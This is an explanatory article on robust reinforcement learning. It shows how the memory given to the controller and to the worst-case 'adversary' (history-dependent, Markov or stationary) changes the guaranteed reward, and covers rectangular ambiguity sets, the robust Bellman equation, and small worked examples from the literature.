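# Memory of the controller and of the adversary in robust reinforcement learning

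## What is a robust decision problem, and what can each side remember?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The program usually learns in a simulator or from recorded data, and the world in which it later works seldom matches either exactly. Robust reinforcement learning handles this mismatch by looking for a policy that does well in the worst environment from a given set. This problem is usually described as a game between a controller, which picks actions to raise the total reward, and an imagined adversary (many papers write "nature"), which picks the environment's probabilities to lower it. The adversary is used to state a guarantee and need not correspond to a real opponent.

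A game must specify what information each player can use. The controller might remember the whole history or see only the current state. The adversary might be able to change the probabilities during play or might have to fix them permanently. Most models give the controller full memory and the adversary none. Whether this difference changes the reward that the controller can guarantee depends on some fairly fine distinctions, which need their own terms.

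### The decision problem without an adversary

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step the controller sees the current state $s$, picks an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities make up the transition kernel. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, regardless of earlier states and actions. A policy is the controller's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve randomness. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

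Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of introductory notes, works with an example of three states: a start $s_0$, a good state $G$ and a bad state $B$. Only the choice at $s_0$ matters. Action $a_1$ leads to $G$ with probability $p$ and to $B$ otherwise; action $a_2$ swaps the two probabilities. From $G$ or $B$ the process goes straight back to $s_0$. A visit to $G$ pays 1 and everything else pays 0. If the controller plays $a_1$ with probability $x$ on every visit to $s_0$, it reaches $G$ each time with probability

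$$q = xp + (1-x)(1-p),$$

and since the visits to $G$ or $B$ fall on the odd steps, the total discounted reward is $q(\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots) = q\,\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that comes to $4.74\,q$. A controller that knows $p$ has an easy job: always $a_1$ if $p$ is above one half, always $a_2$ if it is below.

This solution does not use the past. In any finite, discounted Markov decision process with a known kernel, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and never changes over time does as well as any policy that uses the full history. Once the current state is known, the past adds no information about the future. Memory can therefore help only when the kernel is uncertain.

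### The ambiguity set, and who commits first

Suppose that the controller does not know $p$. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ contains all the kernels against which the controller wants to be safe. In practice it often comes from data: the modeller estimates the kernel from recorded transitions and admits every kernel whose entries lie within some margin of the estimate, with a wider margin where observations are few. The robust problem is then

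$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \inf_{\kappa \in K}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\kappa}\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \dots \big].$$

Here $\Pi$ is the class of policies available to the controller, and $K$ is the class of strategies available to the adversary, who chooses probabilities from $\mathcal{P}$. The symbols sup and inf mean maximum and minimum, except that no single choice has to attain them. The formula's left-to-right order means that the controller commits to a policy $\pi$ first, and the adversary responds knowing $\pi$. The resulting max-min value is the best reward the controller can guarantee.

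If the true kernel lies in the ambiguity set, the optimal robust policy earns at least the max-min value in the real environment, because the adversary could have chosen that kernel. So if a set built from data contains the true kernel with probability 95 per cent, this guarantee holds with at least that probability.

The value of the problem can depend on who commits first. In the three-state example, suppose there are two candidate kernels, $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, and the controller uses the same $x$ on every visit. If the controller commits first, the adversary picks whichever $p$ makes $q$ smaller, so $q = \min(x, 1-x)$. The controller then does best with $x = 1/2$, which gives a value of 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. If the adversary had to commit to $p$ first, the controller would play the matching action and reach $G$ every time, for a value of 4.74. This is the min-max value, the lowest reward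 the adversary can force on a controller who knows the adversary's strategy before choosing. It is never smaller than the max-min value, here 2.37, because the controller never does worse by choosing second.

An adversary that replies to $\pi$ knows the whole policy, including how the controller will respond to events, but it does not know the random draws in advance. Whether it may adjust to those draws after they occur depends on its memory.

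### Memory on each side

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses one notation for both players. When the controller acts at time $t$, it has seen the history $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, s_t)$. The adversary moves after the controller, so its history $g_t = (h_t, a_t)$ also includes the controller's latest action. The controller's policy is a sequence of rules $\pi_t$ that give probabilities for actions, and the adversary's strategy is a sequence of rules $\kappa_t$ that give probabilities for the next state. Classes of policies and strategies differ in how much of the history their rules may use.

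| Type of strategy | Controller | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | $\pi_t(a \mid h_t)$, class $\Pi_H$ | $\kappa_t(s' \mid g_t)$, class $K_H$ |
| Markov | $\pi_t(a \mid s_t)$, class $\Pi_M$ | $\kappa_t(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$, class $K_M$ |
| Stationary | $\pi(a \mid s_t)$, class $\Pi_S$ | $\kappa(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$, class $K_S$ |

A history-dependent player can react to anything that has happened. A Markov player's rule may differ between step 5 and step 50, but it cannot depend on how the process reached its current state. A Markov adversary can therefore vary the transition probabilities over time, but only on a schedule fixed before play begins. A stationary player applies the same rule at every step, so a stationary adversary amounts to one fixed transition kernel.

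Wang and colleagues use "Markov time-homogeneous" to mean stationary, and older work uses "static". The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, calls uncertainty static if the adversary must repeat its earlier choice when the same state and action recur, and dynamic if it may choose again each time.

Three classes for each side make nine pairings.

| | Adversary history-dependent | Adversary Markov | Adversary stationary |
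|---|---|---|---|
| **Controller history-dependent** | both react to the whole past | controller reacts, probabilities follow a timetable | controller reacts, probabilities never change |
| **Controller Markov** | controller follows a timetable, adversary reacts | both follow timetables | controller follows a timetable, probabilities never change |
| **Controller stationary** | one fixed rule, adversary reacts | one fixed rule, probabilities follow a timetable | one fixed rule against one fixed kernel |

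Write $v(\Pi, K)$ for the max-min value of a pairing. For a given ambiguity set the values obey a simple ordering. Whatever the adversary's class $K$,

$$v(\Pi_H, K) \;\ge\; v(\Pi_M, K) \;\ge\; v(\Pi_S, K),$$

and whatever the controller's class $\Pi$,

$$v(\Pi, K_H) \;\le\; v(\Pi, K_M) \;\le\; v(\Pi, K_S).$$

More memory for the controller never lowers the value, and more memory for the adversary never raises it. This follows solely from the nesting of the strategy classes. Every stationary strategy is a Markov strategy that does not change over time, and every Markov strategy is a history-dependent strategy that makes no use of the earlier path. More memory therefore lets the controller maximize, or the adversary minimize, over a set that still contains all its previous strategies.

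The value therefore never decreases toward the top right corner of the table. That corner pairs a controller with full memory against a fixed kernel, and it is the most favourable of the nine pairings for the controller. Grand-Clément defines a robust Markov decision process as this problem and remarks on the asymmetry when he introduces it. The inequalities are weak, however, and for some ambiguity sets all nine values are equal.

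### Rectangularity: what the adversary knows when it chooses

The adversary's power depends on both its memory of the past and its knowledge of the present, meaning the current state and the action the controller has just taken. In this literature, the shape of the ambiguity set encodes the adversary's knowledge of the present through a property called rectangularity.

Suilen and colleagues illustrate the possible shapes with one small model. In state 0, action $a$ leads to state 1 with probability $y$, and action $b$ leads there with probability $z$. In state 2, the process returns to state 0 with probability $w$.

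If $y$, $z$ and $w$ can each take any value between 0.1 and 0.9, regardless of the others, the resulting set is SA-rectangular, meaning that it is a product $\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ with one factor per state-action pair. If we instead restrict $y$ to between 0.1 and 0.4 and require $z = 2y$, with $w$ still free, the two actions in state 0 are linked, but state 2 is still independent of state 0. The set is then S-rectangular, a product $\mathcal{P} = \prod_s \mathcal{P}_s$ with one factor per state. If we also require $w = y$, the set is non-rectangular because a choice made for state 0 also determines what happens in state 2.

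The constraints on the adversary's choices correspond to what it can see when it chooses. If it can set the probabilities for each state-action pair independently, it does as well by choosing in advance as by waiting to see the state and action. If the probabilities for different actions in one state are linked, it must choose them together, as though it saw the state but not the action. A non-rectangular adversary must choose the probabilities for every state together, as though it did not yet know the state. Wang and colleagues express this in terms of histories. At time $t$, an SA-rectangular adversary sees $(g_{t-1}, s_t, a_t)$, an S-rectangular one sees $(g_{t-1}, s_t)$, and a non-rectangular one sees only $g_{t-1}$. A stationary adversary fills in its table once, so it doesn't literally see the state or action, but the same distinctions describe which probabilities it can choose independently.

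The paper's inventory example shows why the type of rectangularity matters to a modeller. A shop has stock $I_t$ at time $t$, orders a further quantity $a_t$, and faces random demand $D_t$. The next day's stock is $I_{t+1} = \max(I_t + a_t - D_t,\, 0)$. (The paper prints a plus sign in front of $D_t$, which works only if demand counts as a negative number.) The adversary chooses the probability law of the demand. A natural assumption is that this law may vary with the stock on hand but not with the order just placed, which gives an S-rectangular set. Under SA-rectangularity the adversary may pick a different law for each size of order, so it can make demand weak whenever the shop has ordered a lot and strong whenever it has ordered little. Few shops face demand that works against their orders in this way. Requiring the same law at every stock level seems reasonable for many goods, but it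 ties the states together and makes the set non-rectangular.

Suilen and colleagues give a one-step example of how much an adversary can gain by seeing the controller's action. Action $a$ gives a reward of 50 with probability $y$ and 100 otherwise. Action $b$ gives 100 with probability $y$ and 50 otherwise. The adversary chooses $y$ between 0.1 and 0.9. If it sees the action, it sets $y = 0.9$ after $a$ and $y = 0.1$ after $b$, so the controller's expected reward is $0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 100 = 55$ in both cases. If it cannot see the action, its best choice is $y = 0.5$, and the expected reward is 75 for either action.

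In the max-min problem the adversary knows the policy, so if the controller always plays $a$, the adversary can reduce the expected reward to 55 without observing the action. To secure 75, the controller has to choose between $a$ and $b$ with equal probability. Its expected reward is then the average of $100 - 50y$ and $50 + 50y$, which is 75 for every $y$. Hiding the action from the adversary therefore helps only if the controller randomises. This is why S-rectangular problems in general require randomised policies, while SA-rectangular ones do not.

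A modeller can loosen any ambiguity set into a rectangular one by dropping the ties. In the small model with $z = 2y$ and $w = y$, dropping the tie between states lets $w$ range freely from 0.1 to 0.4. Dropping the tie between actions as well lets $z$ range freely from 0.2 to 0.8. Each step gives the adversary more kernels to choose from, so the max-min value cannot rise. Loosening the set for convenience may therefore produce a policy that guards against environments the original set excluded.

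### The robust Bellman equation

The convenience is considerable, though. With an S-rectangular set the adversary's choice in one state places no restriction on its choices elsewhere, so one can try to solve the problem one step at a time. Let $u(s)$ stand for the value of being in state $s$. The robust Bellman equation requires, for every state,

$$u(s) = \sup_{\phi}\; \inf_{p_s \in \mathcal{P}_s}\; \sum_{a} \phi(a)\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_{s,a}(s')\, u(s') \right].$$

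The controller picks a probability distribution $\phi$ over actions, the adversary answers with a block of transition probabilities for state $s$, and the controller receives the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it lands. If the set is SA-rectangular, the adversary can minimise separately for each action and the right-hand side shrinks to a plain maximum over actions:

$$u(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, u(s') \right].$$

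In the three-state example, with $p$ equal to 0 or 1, the equation gives $u(G) = 1 + \gamma u(s_0)$ and $u(B) = \gamma u(s_0)$. At $s_0$ the controller's best single-step choice is to mix the two actions equally, which reaches $G$ half the time. So $u(s_0) = \gamma\left(\tfrac12 + \gamma u(s_0)\right)$, which gives $u(s_0) = \gamma/(2(1-\gamma^2))$, the same 2.37 as before.

Discounting ensures that the equation has exactly one bounded solution. Suppose two guesses at the values, $u$ and $w$, differ by at most $d$ in any state, and we put each into the right-hand side. For any fixed $\phi$ and $p_s$, the immediate rewards cancel, leaving $\gamma$ times an average of differences no larger than $d$, so the two results differ by at most $\gamma d$. Taking the worst case over $p_s$ and then the best case over $\phi$ cannot widen this gap. Each pass through the equation therefore shrinks the gap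 between any two guesses to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, and repeated passes converge to a single solution $u^*$ from any starting point. At $\gamma = 0.9$, forty-four passes cut the initial error to less than a hundredth of its size. This procedure, called value iteration, is also a practical way to compute $u^*$ whenever one can solve the one-step problem.

Grand-Clément points out that the convergence argument does not rely on rectangularity, but that rectangularity is needed to give the solution $u^*$ a meaning. He proves that, for a compact (closed and bounded) S-rectangular set, $u^*$ is the best guarantee a stationary policy can achieve against a fixed kernel. The equation alone does not determine whether a controller with memory could guarantee more.

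Wang and colleagues define the dynamic programming principle for a pair of classes. The pair $(\Pi, K)$ satisfies the principle if, for every distribution $\mu$ of the starting state, the average of $u^*(s_0)$ under $\mu$ equals the max-min value $v(\Pi, K)$ from that start. The same equation can therefore be correct for one pairing and wrong for another. Some pairings satisfy the principle for every S-rectangular set, and others satisfy it only under further conditions on the set or on the controller's freedom to randomise.

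When the principle holds, the solution also yields a stationary policy that, on every visit to a state, uses a distribution $\phi$ attaining the maximum on the right-hand side of the equation. This policy is optimal for the max-min problem, even if the class $\Pi$ contains policies with unlimited memory. Such a $\phi$ always exists if the controller can randomise freely over finitely many actions. If the modeller has restricted the permitted distributions so that none attains the maximum, the controller can instead use one that comes within $\eta$ of it in each state. The total loss is then at most $\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \eta/(1-\gamma)$. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the loss is at most 0.1, whereas discounted rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to 100.

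Nearly all reinforcement learning algorithms, including robust ones, solve some version of a Bellman equation, so much software depends on the principle whether or not its users have checked that it holds. Wang and colleagues prove that $u^*$ never exceeds the max-min value, whatever the two sides can remember. If the principle fails for an S-rectangular set, $u^*$ therefore underestimates that value. A policy computed from the equation still achieves its guaranteed reward, but a controller that used its memory could have guaranteed more.

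## Why is the controller usually given a memory and the adversary denied one?

A modeller can consistently give the controller a memory and deny the adversary one. The controller's policy is a program, so what it records and uses is a design choice. Giving the adversary a memory means assuming that the real transition probabilities might depend on what has happened so far, and the modeller may reject that assumption.

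### One fixed kernel, poorly known

In the most common application, the environment has a single fixed transition kernel, which the modeller can only estimate. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from the problem that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and estimates of these are often far from accurate. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use a recorded history of the process to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then look for the policy with the best worst case over that region. The adversary in such a model represents the modeller's ignorance of the true kernel. It picks the worst kernel in the region because the data cannot rule that kernel out.

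The way modellers build these regions already presupposes a fixed kernel. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a report that became a journal article in 2005, gives the construction in full. Suppose the records contain $n$ occasions on which the controller took action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat p$ be the observed frequencies of the next states. Relative entropy, $D(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_{s'} p(s')\log\big(p(s')/\hat p(s')\big)$, measures how far another distribution $p$ lies from $\hat p$, and is zero only if the two agree. The ambiguity set for this state-action pair is

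$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \left\{\, p : D(p\,\|\,\hat p) \le \frac{F^{-1}_{|S|-1}(\omega)}{2n} \right\},$$

where $\omega$ is the desired confidence level, $|S|$ is the number of states and $F_{|S|-1}$ is the distribution function of a chi-squared variable with $|S|-1$ degrees of freedom. With three states and $\omega = 0.95$, the numerator is 5.99, so the bound is about 0.030 after 100 observations and 0.003 after 1,000.

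The set shrinks because every observation is another draw from the same distribution, which follows from Iyengar's stated premise that the underlying chain is stationary. If the probabilities had been changing all along, a thousand observations would reveal only something like their average over the recording period, and the 95 per cent confidence level would not apply to tomorrow's kernel. A modeller who lets an adversary choose afresh from this set on every visit therefore contradicts the stationarity premise used to build it.

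Iyengar's main results concern a dynamic adversary, which may choose new probabilities on every visit to a state. He writes that this adversary is inappropriate where the true probabilities are fixed and the decision maker can only estimate them. For those applications he prefers a static adversary, which chooses only once.

He illustrates the danger of too much freedom with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Let $\alpha$ be the share of blue balls, anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The ball is not green with probability $1/3 + \alpha$, and a ball that is not green is red with probability $(1/3)/(1/3+\alpha)$. The product is 1/3 whatever $\alpha$ may be, as it must be with 30 red balls out of 90. But an adversary that chooses separately at each stage can use $\alpha$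 for the announcement and a different $\alpha'$ for the reveal, and the probability of red becomes

$$\frac13 \cdot \frac{1/3+\alpha}{1/3+\alpha'}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha' = 2/3$ this is one ninth. With the two values exchanged it is 1. The controller ends up preparing for urns that nobody could have filled. (The announcement and the reveal are different states here, so taking away the adversary's memory would not be enough; the modeller would also have to tie the two states together.)

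Repetition over time matters more directly in medicine. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) mentions patients whose progress from one health state to the next depends on shared factors such as genetic background. A doctor may not know these factors, but they are the same at every appointment. An adversary that could change a patient's genes between visits would not represent any real patient, so a policy hedged against it would give up reward without any benefit.

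None of this is a reason to restrict the controller, whose guaranteed reward never falls when it is given more memory. But Grand-Clément points out that history-dependent policies can be hard to store and deploy. With three states and two actions, there are up to $3^{11} \times 2^{10}$, or about 181 million, possible histories by step 10. A real program would keep a summary instead, such as a count of each observed transition. This difficulty is a good reason to use a stationary policy where one does equally well, but it isn't evidence that one does.

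### How the convention took hold

Research on Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities goes back at least to the 1960s. Iyengar cites a 1968 thesis by Satia and a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Wang and colleagues classify papers by the memory of each side. The earliest they list, *Minimax control of discrete-time stochastic systems* (2002) by González-Trejo, Hernández-Lerma and Hoyos-Reyes, gives both the controller and the adversary the full history. The later papers include several unequal pairings. Iyengar paired a history-dependent controller with a Markov adversary, and then compared Markov and stationary adversaries for a controller restricted to stationary policies. Nilim and El Ghaoui studied a Markov controller against probabilities that vary over time and against probabilities that stay fixed. Xu and Mannor, in *Distributionally robust Markov decision processes*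 (2010), studied a history-dependent controller against both kinds of adversary, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem considered only fixed probabilities.

| Work | Controller | Adversary | Ambiguity set |
|---|---|---|---|
| González-Trejo and colleagues, 2002 | history-dependent | history-dependent | SA-rectangular |
| Iyengar, 2005 | history-dependent; stationary | Markov; also stationary when the controller is stationary | SA-rectangular |
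| Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005 | Markov; stationary | Markov; stationary | SA-rectangular |
| Xu and Mannor, 2010 | history-dependent | Markov; stationary | convex, S-rectangular |
| Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013 | history-dependent | stationary | S-rectangular, with some results beyond |

In February 2026, Wang and Si described a controller with full memory against an adversary committed to one transition kernel as the standard formulation. Grand-Clément's notes also treat the fixed kernel as the main model, with transition probabilities that vary over time as one of its extensions.

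Iyengar's comparison of his two adversaries gave an early hint that the asymmetry might matter. He proved that a stationary policy has the same worst-case value in the static and the dynamic model. Once the controller commits to a stationary policy, the adversary faces an ordinary decision problem. Its actions are the next-state distributions it may pick, and its aim is to keep the reward low. In such a problem, a fixed rule can do as well as any rule that changes over time. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider had shown in 2001, for convex sets and stationary policies, that the best policies on both sides are the same in the two models. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.) Iyengar extended the comparison to non-convex sets and to every stationary policy, optimal or not.

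He then remarked that the converse is false, because a stationary policy is not the controller's best reply to a static adversary. He gave no proof but cited Thomas Cover's work on "universal" investment strategies, which do nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed portfolio chosen with hindsight. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem later noted, also without a counterexample, that non-convex S-rectangular sets could cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues eventually supplied a counterexample.

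Iyengar made his remark about SA-rectangular sets. For those sets, Wang and colleagues prove that the dynamic programming principle holds in all nine pairings of memory, so some stationary policy attains the max-min value or comes arbitrarily close to it. If "best" refers to the worst case, the remark is therefore wrong. The reference to Cover suggests another reading. A policy that learns can earn more reward than a cautious stationary one whenever the true kernel is better than the worst kernel, even though both have the same guarantee. On that reading the remark is correct, but it concerns performance under the true kernel rather than the max-min value.

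### Citing a theorem about a different adversary

Later research on learning algorithms has mixed the two models. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues list six works with a stationary adversary, published between 2021 and 2023. All six cite Iyengar for the Bellman equation and the optimality of stationary deterministic policies, but Iyengar's principal theorem concerns a Markov adversary. The list includes work on learning from recorded data, learning from a simulator, and a robust form of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Jose Blanchet, a co-author of the Wang paper, also co-wrote two of the six.

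The solution of the robust Bellman equation never exceeds the max-min value, so using the borrowed theorem can only understate what a controller with memory could guarantee against a fixed kernel. The mismatch is harmless in these six cases because this line of research uses SA-rectangular sets, for which the equation gives the right value against all three types of adversary. Wang and colleagues present their result as the foundation that the earlier papers lacked.

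The slip is also harmless for S-rectangular sets that are convex and compact, provided the controller may randomise freely. It is harmless too if the policy is claimed only to be the best stationary one, because a stationary policy has the same worst case against an adversary with or without memory. The slip matters if the policy is claimed to be optimal among all policies and the set is S-rectangular but not convex, as in the three-state example with $p$ equal to 0 or 1. It can also matter for a convex S-rectangular set if the controller may not randomise. That restriction is common in medicine, where, as Wang and colleagues observe, assigning treatments by lottery is often neither legal nor ethical.

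### When a fixed kernel is the wrong picture

In the shop example, the distribution of demand for a product can change from day to day, even if each day's demand is unrelated to the shop's earlier orders. A Markov adversary fits this case.

How much drift matters depends on how soon the process returns to the same state. Iyengar compares routing on roads with routing in data networks, where the delay on each link is uncertain in both cases. A vehicle takes a long time to return to the same junction, and the delays may well have changed by then. Data networks run so much faster that the delays may hardly change between visits. He therefore considers an adversary that chooses again at each visit more suitable for roads, and a fixed one more suitable for data networks, though the two problems look the same mathematically.

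A controller that exploits the adversary's lack of memory relies on the kernel staying fixed, and it can do badly if the kernel changes. Suppose that in the three-state example it picks an action at random on its first visit to $s_0$, learns from the outcome which action leads to $G$, and always uses that action afterwards. It reaches the good state on every later visit if $p$ stays at 0 or 1, but the bad state on every later visit if $p$ flips once, right after the first visit. With the flip, its expected reward is $\gamma/2$, or 0.45 at $\gamma = 0.9$, whereas a controller that chose each action with probability 1/2 on every visit would have an expected reward of 2.37 whatever happened to $p$.

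The Markov adversary, by contrast, overstates how fast conditions change. It can jump from one end of the ambiguity set to the other between consecutive steps, which the demand for groceries seldom does. None of the three classes limits the speed of change, so a modeller who believes in slow drift must assume no change, allow arbitrarily fast change, or build the limit into the states.

Hidden state is a subtler problem. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulator may leave out variables that influence the real system, which is then not Markov in the states the controller sees. Suppose a machine fails on a given day with probability 0.1 if it is sound and 0.5 if it is worn. Each repair makes it sound, and overnight a sound machine becomes worn with probability 0.2. The controller sees only whether the machine is running. The chance of failure is 10 per cent on the first day after a repair.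 If the machine survives, the chance rises to $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 18 per cent, on the second day, and if it survives again, to about 22 per cent on the third. The probability of failure therefore depends on when the last repair took place, even though the visible state is the same each day. A fixed kernel on the visible states cannot reproduce this pattern, and neither can a sequence of kernels set in advance, because nobody knows beforehand when the repairs will happen. A history-dependent adversary can reproduce it if the ambiguity set allows failure probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5.

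A stationary adversary is enough when the hidden fact never changes. If the machine had been either sound or worn for its entire life, each possibility would correspond to one fixed kernel. Any policy's expected reward would be an average of its rewards under the two kernels, and so no lower than the worse of them. A stationary adversary that may choose either kernel therefore covers this case, as well as the patient with unknown genes. The controller needs protection from an adversary with memory only if the hidden variable changes over time.

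The case for such an adversary is strongest when the environment contains other decision makers. Wang and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to bid for online advertising space. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, and no bidder can do better than to bid what the space is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so bidding the full value is no longer the best strategy. The advertising industry has recently moved from second-price to first-price rules, so a program trained under the old rules may have to bid under the new ones.

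Suppose a slot is worth 10 to the program and the highest rival bid is 6. Under second-price rules a bid of 10 wins the slot for 6 and leaves a profit of 4. Under first-price rules the same bid leaves nothing, while a bid just above 6 leaves almost 4. The best bid now depends on what the rivals will do, and the rivals can study the program's past bids. If they notice that it usually bids a little over 6, they may bid 7 next time. From the program's side, the probability of winning with a given bid then depends on its own earlier behaviour, which neither a fixed kernel nor a timetable can express. (The model would also have to record the price paid as part of the next state, since the change of rules affects the cost of winning as well as its probability.)

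A complete model of how every competitor learns would probably be too complicated to specify, let alone solve. Wang and colleagues suggest the history-dependent adversary as a workable approximation. It is pessimistic because the adversary aims only to lower the program's reward, whereas competing bidders want to win advertising space cheaply and harm the program only where its interests conflict with theirs. How much caution this adds depends on the ambiguity set, and a set wide enough to cover every possible response may leave the program with hardly any profitable bid.

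### Matching the adversary to the error

| Source of error | Suitable adversary | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data about a stable system | stationary | one true kernel exists, and the data do not identify it |
| A hidden trait that never changes | stationary | each possible trait corresponds to one kernel |
| Demand, traffic or weather that shifts of its own accord | Markov | the probabilities change over time but do not respond to the path of play |
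| A hidden condition that changes during operation | history-dependent | past events carry information about the present condition |
| Competitors who observe and respond | history-dependent | their behaviour depends on what the controller has done |

Many applications combine several of these errors. A shop may estimate demand poorly, the demand may drift, and a rival may watch the shop's prices. A modeller who is unsure which adversary to assume can safely choose the history-dependent one, since a guarantee against it also covers the weaker adversaries. This choice is also computationally convenient, because for any S-rectangular set the robust Bellman equation gives the correct max-min value against a history-dependent adversary, whatever the controller can remember. The stationary adversary is the easiest of the three to explain, but for some sets it leads to the hardest problem to solve.

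The extra safety does not always lower the guaranteed reward. For SA-rectangular sets, and for convex and compact S-rectangular sets with a controller that can randomise, the max-min value is the same for all three adversaries. In other cases, the modeller may have to accept a lower guaranteed reward to protect against changes that might never occur.

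## How does a controller gain from facing an adversary that cannot adapt?

A controller can exploit an adversary that cannot adapt, either by finding out which kernel the adversary picked or by letting its own actions depend on past events that the adversary cannot take into account. Wang and colleagues constructed three examples, small enough to check by hand, in which such a policy guarantees more than the solution $u^*$ of the robust Bellman equation.

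### Trying one action, then keeping it or switching

The simplest example is the familiar three-state process, except that the start state is now called I and visiting B gives a reward of −1. Visiting G still gives a reward of 1. The adversary still chooses only which of the two actions always leads to G; the other always leads to B.

Let $x$ be the probability that the controller plays $a_1$. The expected reward on the next step is $2x-1$ if $a_1$ is good and $1-2x$ if $a_2$ is good, so the best single-step choice is again $x = 1/2$. The robust Bellman equation at I then reduces to $u(I) = \gamma^2 u(I)$, so $u(I) = 0$. A controller that tosses a fair coin on every visit earns 0 on average, whichever action is good.

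Wang and colleagues compare this with a controller that tosses the coin only once, on its first visit to I, and from then on uses the action that this trial showed to be good. The reward at step 1 is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages 0. At steps 3, 5, 7 and so on the controller collects 1 every time. Its expected total is

$$\gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \gamma^7 + \dots = \frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^2},$$

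or about 3.84 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and it is the same under both kernels. The dynamic programming principle therefore fails for this pairing, because the max-min value is at least 3.84 and the Bellman equation gives 0.

A controller that knew the kernel from the start would earn $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, about 4.74 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The learning controller earns exactly $\gamma$ less, which is the discounted value of the one successful visit it loses by not knowing the kernel. It therefore earns a fraction $\gamma^2$ of the informed controller's total, which is 98 per cent at $\gamma = 0.99$, 81 per cent at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 25 per cent at $\gamma = 0.5$. The share is small under heavy discounting because most of the available reward falls on the first visit, when the learning controller knows nothing.

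Wang and colleagues' policy is optimal, though they do not try to prove it, since any policy that beats 0 makes their point. On the first visit there is no evidence yet about which kernel is in place, so a policy must use the same $x$ under both, and the two possible expected rewards, $2x-1$ and $1-2x$, sum to zero. On each later visit no policy can earn more than 1. The average of a policy's totals under the two kernels is therefore at most $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^2)$, and the lower total cannot exceed that average. Their policy reaches this bound, so the max-min value is 3.84.

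The random first choice also matters. If the controller always began with $a_1$, the adversary would make $a_1$ the bad action, and the controller would lose $\gamma$ before switching. Its guarantee would be $3.84 - 0.90 = 2.94$, still well above 0. For $\gamma$ below about 0.71, however, the early loss would exceed all later gains.

Knowing only the time does not help in this example. If a Markov controller fixes in advance its probability of playing $a_1$ on each visit, its total reward when $a_1$ is good is the negative of its total when $a_2$ is good, so the lower of the two is at most 0. To do better, the controller has to remember which action it tried and where that action led. Wang and colleagues compare its task to a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to decide how long to experiment. In this example, the controller needs only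 one trial to learn which action is good.

### The same process with other adversaries

The gain of 3.84 depends heavily on what the adversary is allowed to do. The table gives worst-case totals at $\gamma = 0.9$ for the two policies above and the best guarantee any policy can achieve.

| Adversary | Coin toss on every visit | One trial, then keep or switch | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, two kernels | 0 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
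| Markov, same two kernels | 0 | −3.84 | 0 |
| Stationary, half-and-half kernel also allowed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary, separate choice for each action | −4.74 | −4.74 | −4.74 |

A Markov adversary can defeat the keep-or-switch policy by making the single flip described earlier right after the first visit, which makes the total −3.84. The adversary doesn't need to see what happened on the first visit, because the controller plays the same action on the second visit whichever one it tried first. Reconsidering after every outcome wouldn't help the controller either, because if it always plays the action that would have worked last time, the adversary can schedule a swap before every visit.

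No other policy does better than 0 against this adversary. Since the adversary knows the policy, it can compute the probability $y_1$ that the controller plays $a_1$ on its first visit, and make $a_1$ bad if $y_1$ is at least one half and $a_2$ bad otherwise. That choice determines how likely each history is by the second visit, so the adversary can average over the histories to find the probability $y_2$ of $a_1$ on that visit, and choose again in the same way. The expected reward on visit $k$ is $-|2y_k - 1|$, which is never positive, so the controller's total is at most 0. Tossing a coin on every visit achieves 0. Wang and colleagues use the same forward construction to prove that, for any S-rectangular set, a controller that may randomise freely can guarantee no more than the Bellman value $u^*$ against a Markov adversary. A history-dependent adversary cannot lower the value any further,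 because the coin-tossing controller averages 0 against every adversary that must choose between these two kernels.

A stationary adversary can also hold the controller to 0 if the ambiguity set includes a kernel under which each action leads to G or B with probability one half. Every visit then has an expected reward of 0, and the controller cannot learn to do better because the two actions are identical. Any convex set that contains the two original kernels must also contain this one, since it is their average. A non-convex set allows a gain from learning but does not guarantee it. For example, the set containing only the two original kernels and their average is not convex, but its max-min value is still 0.

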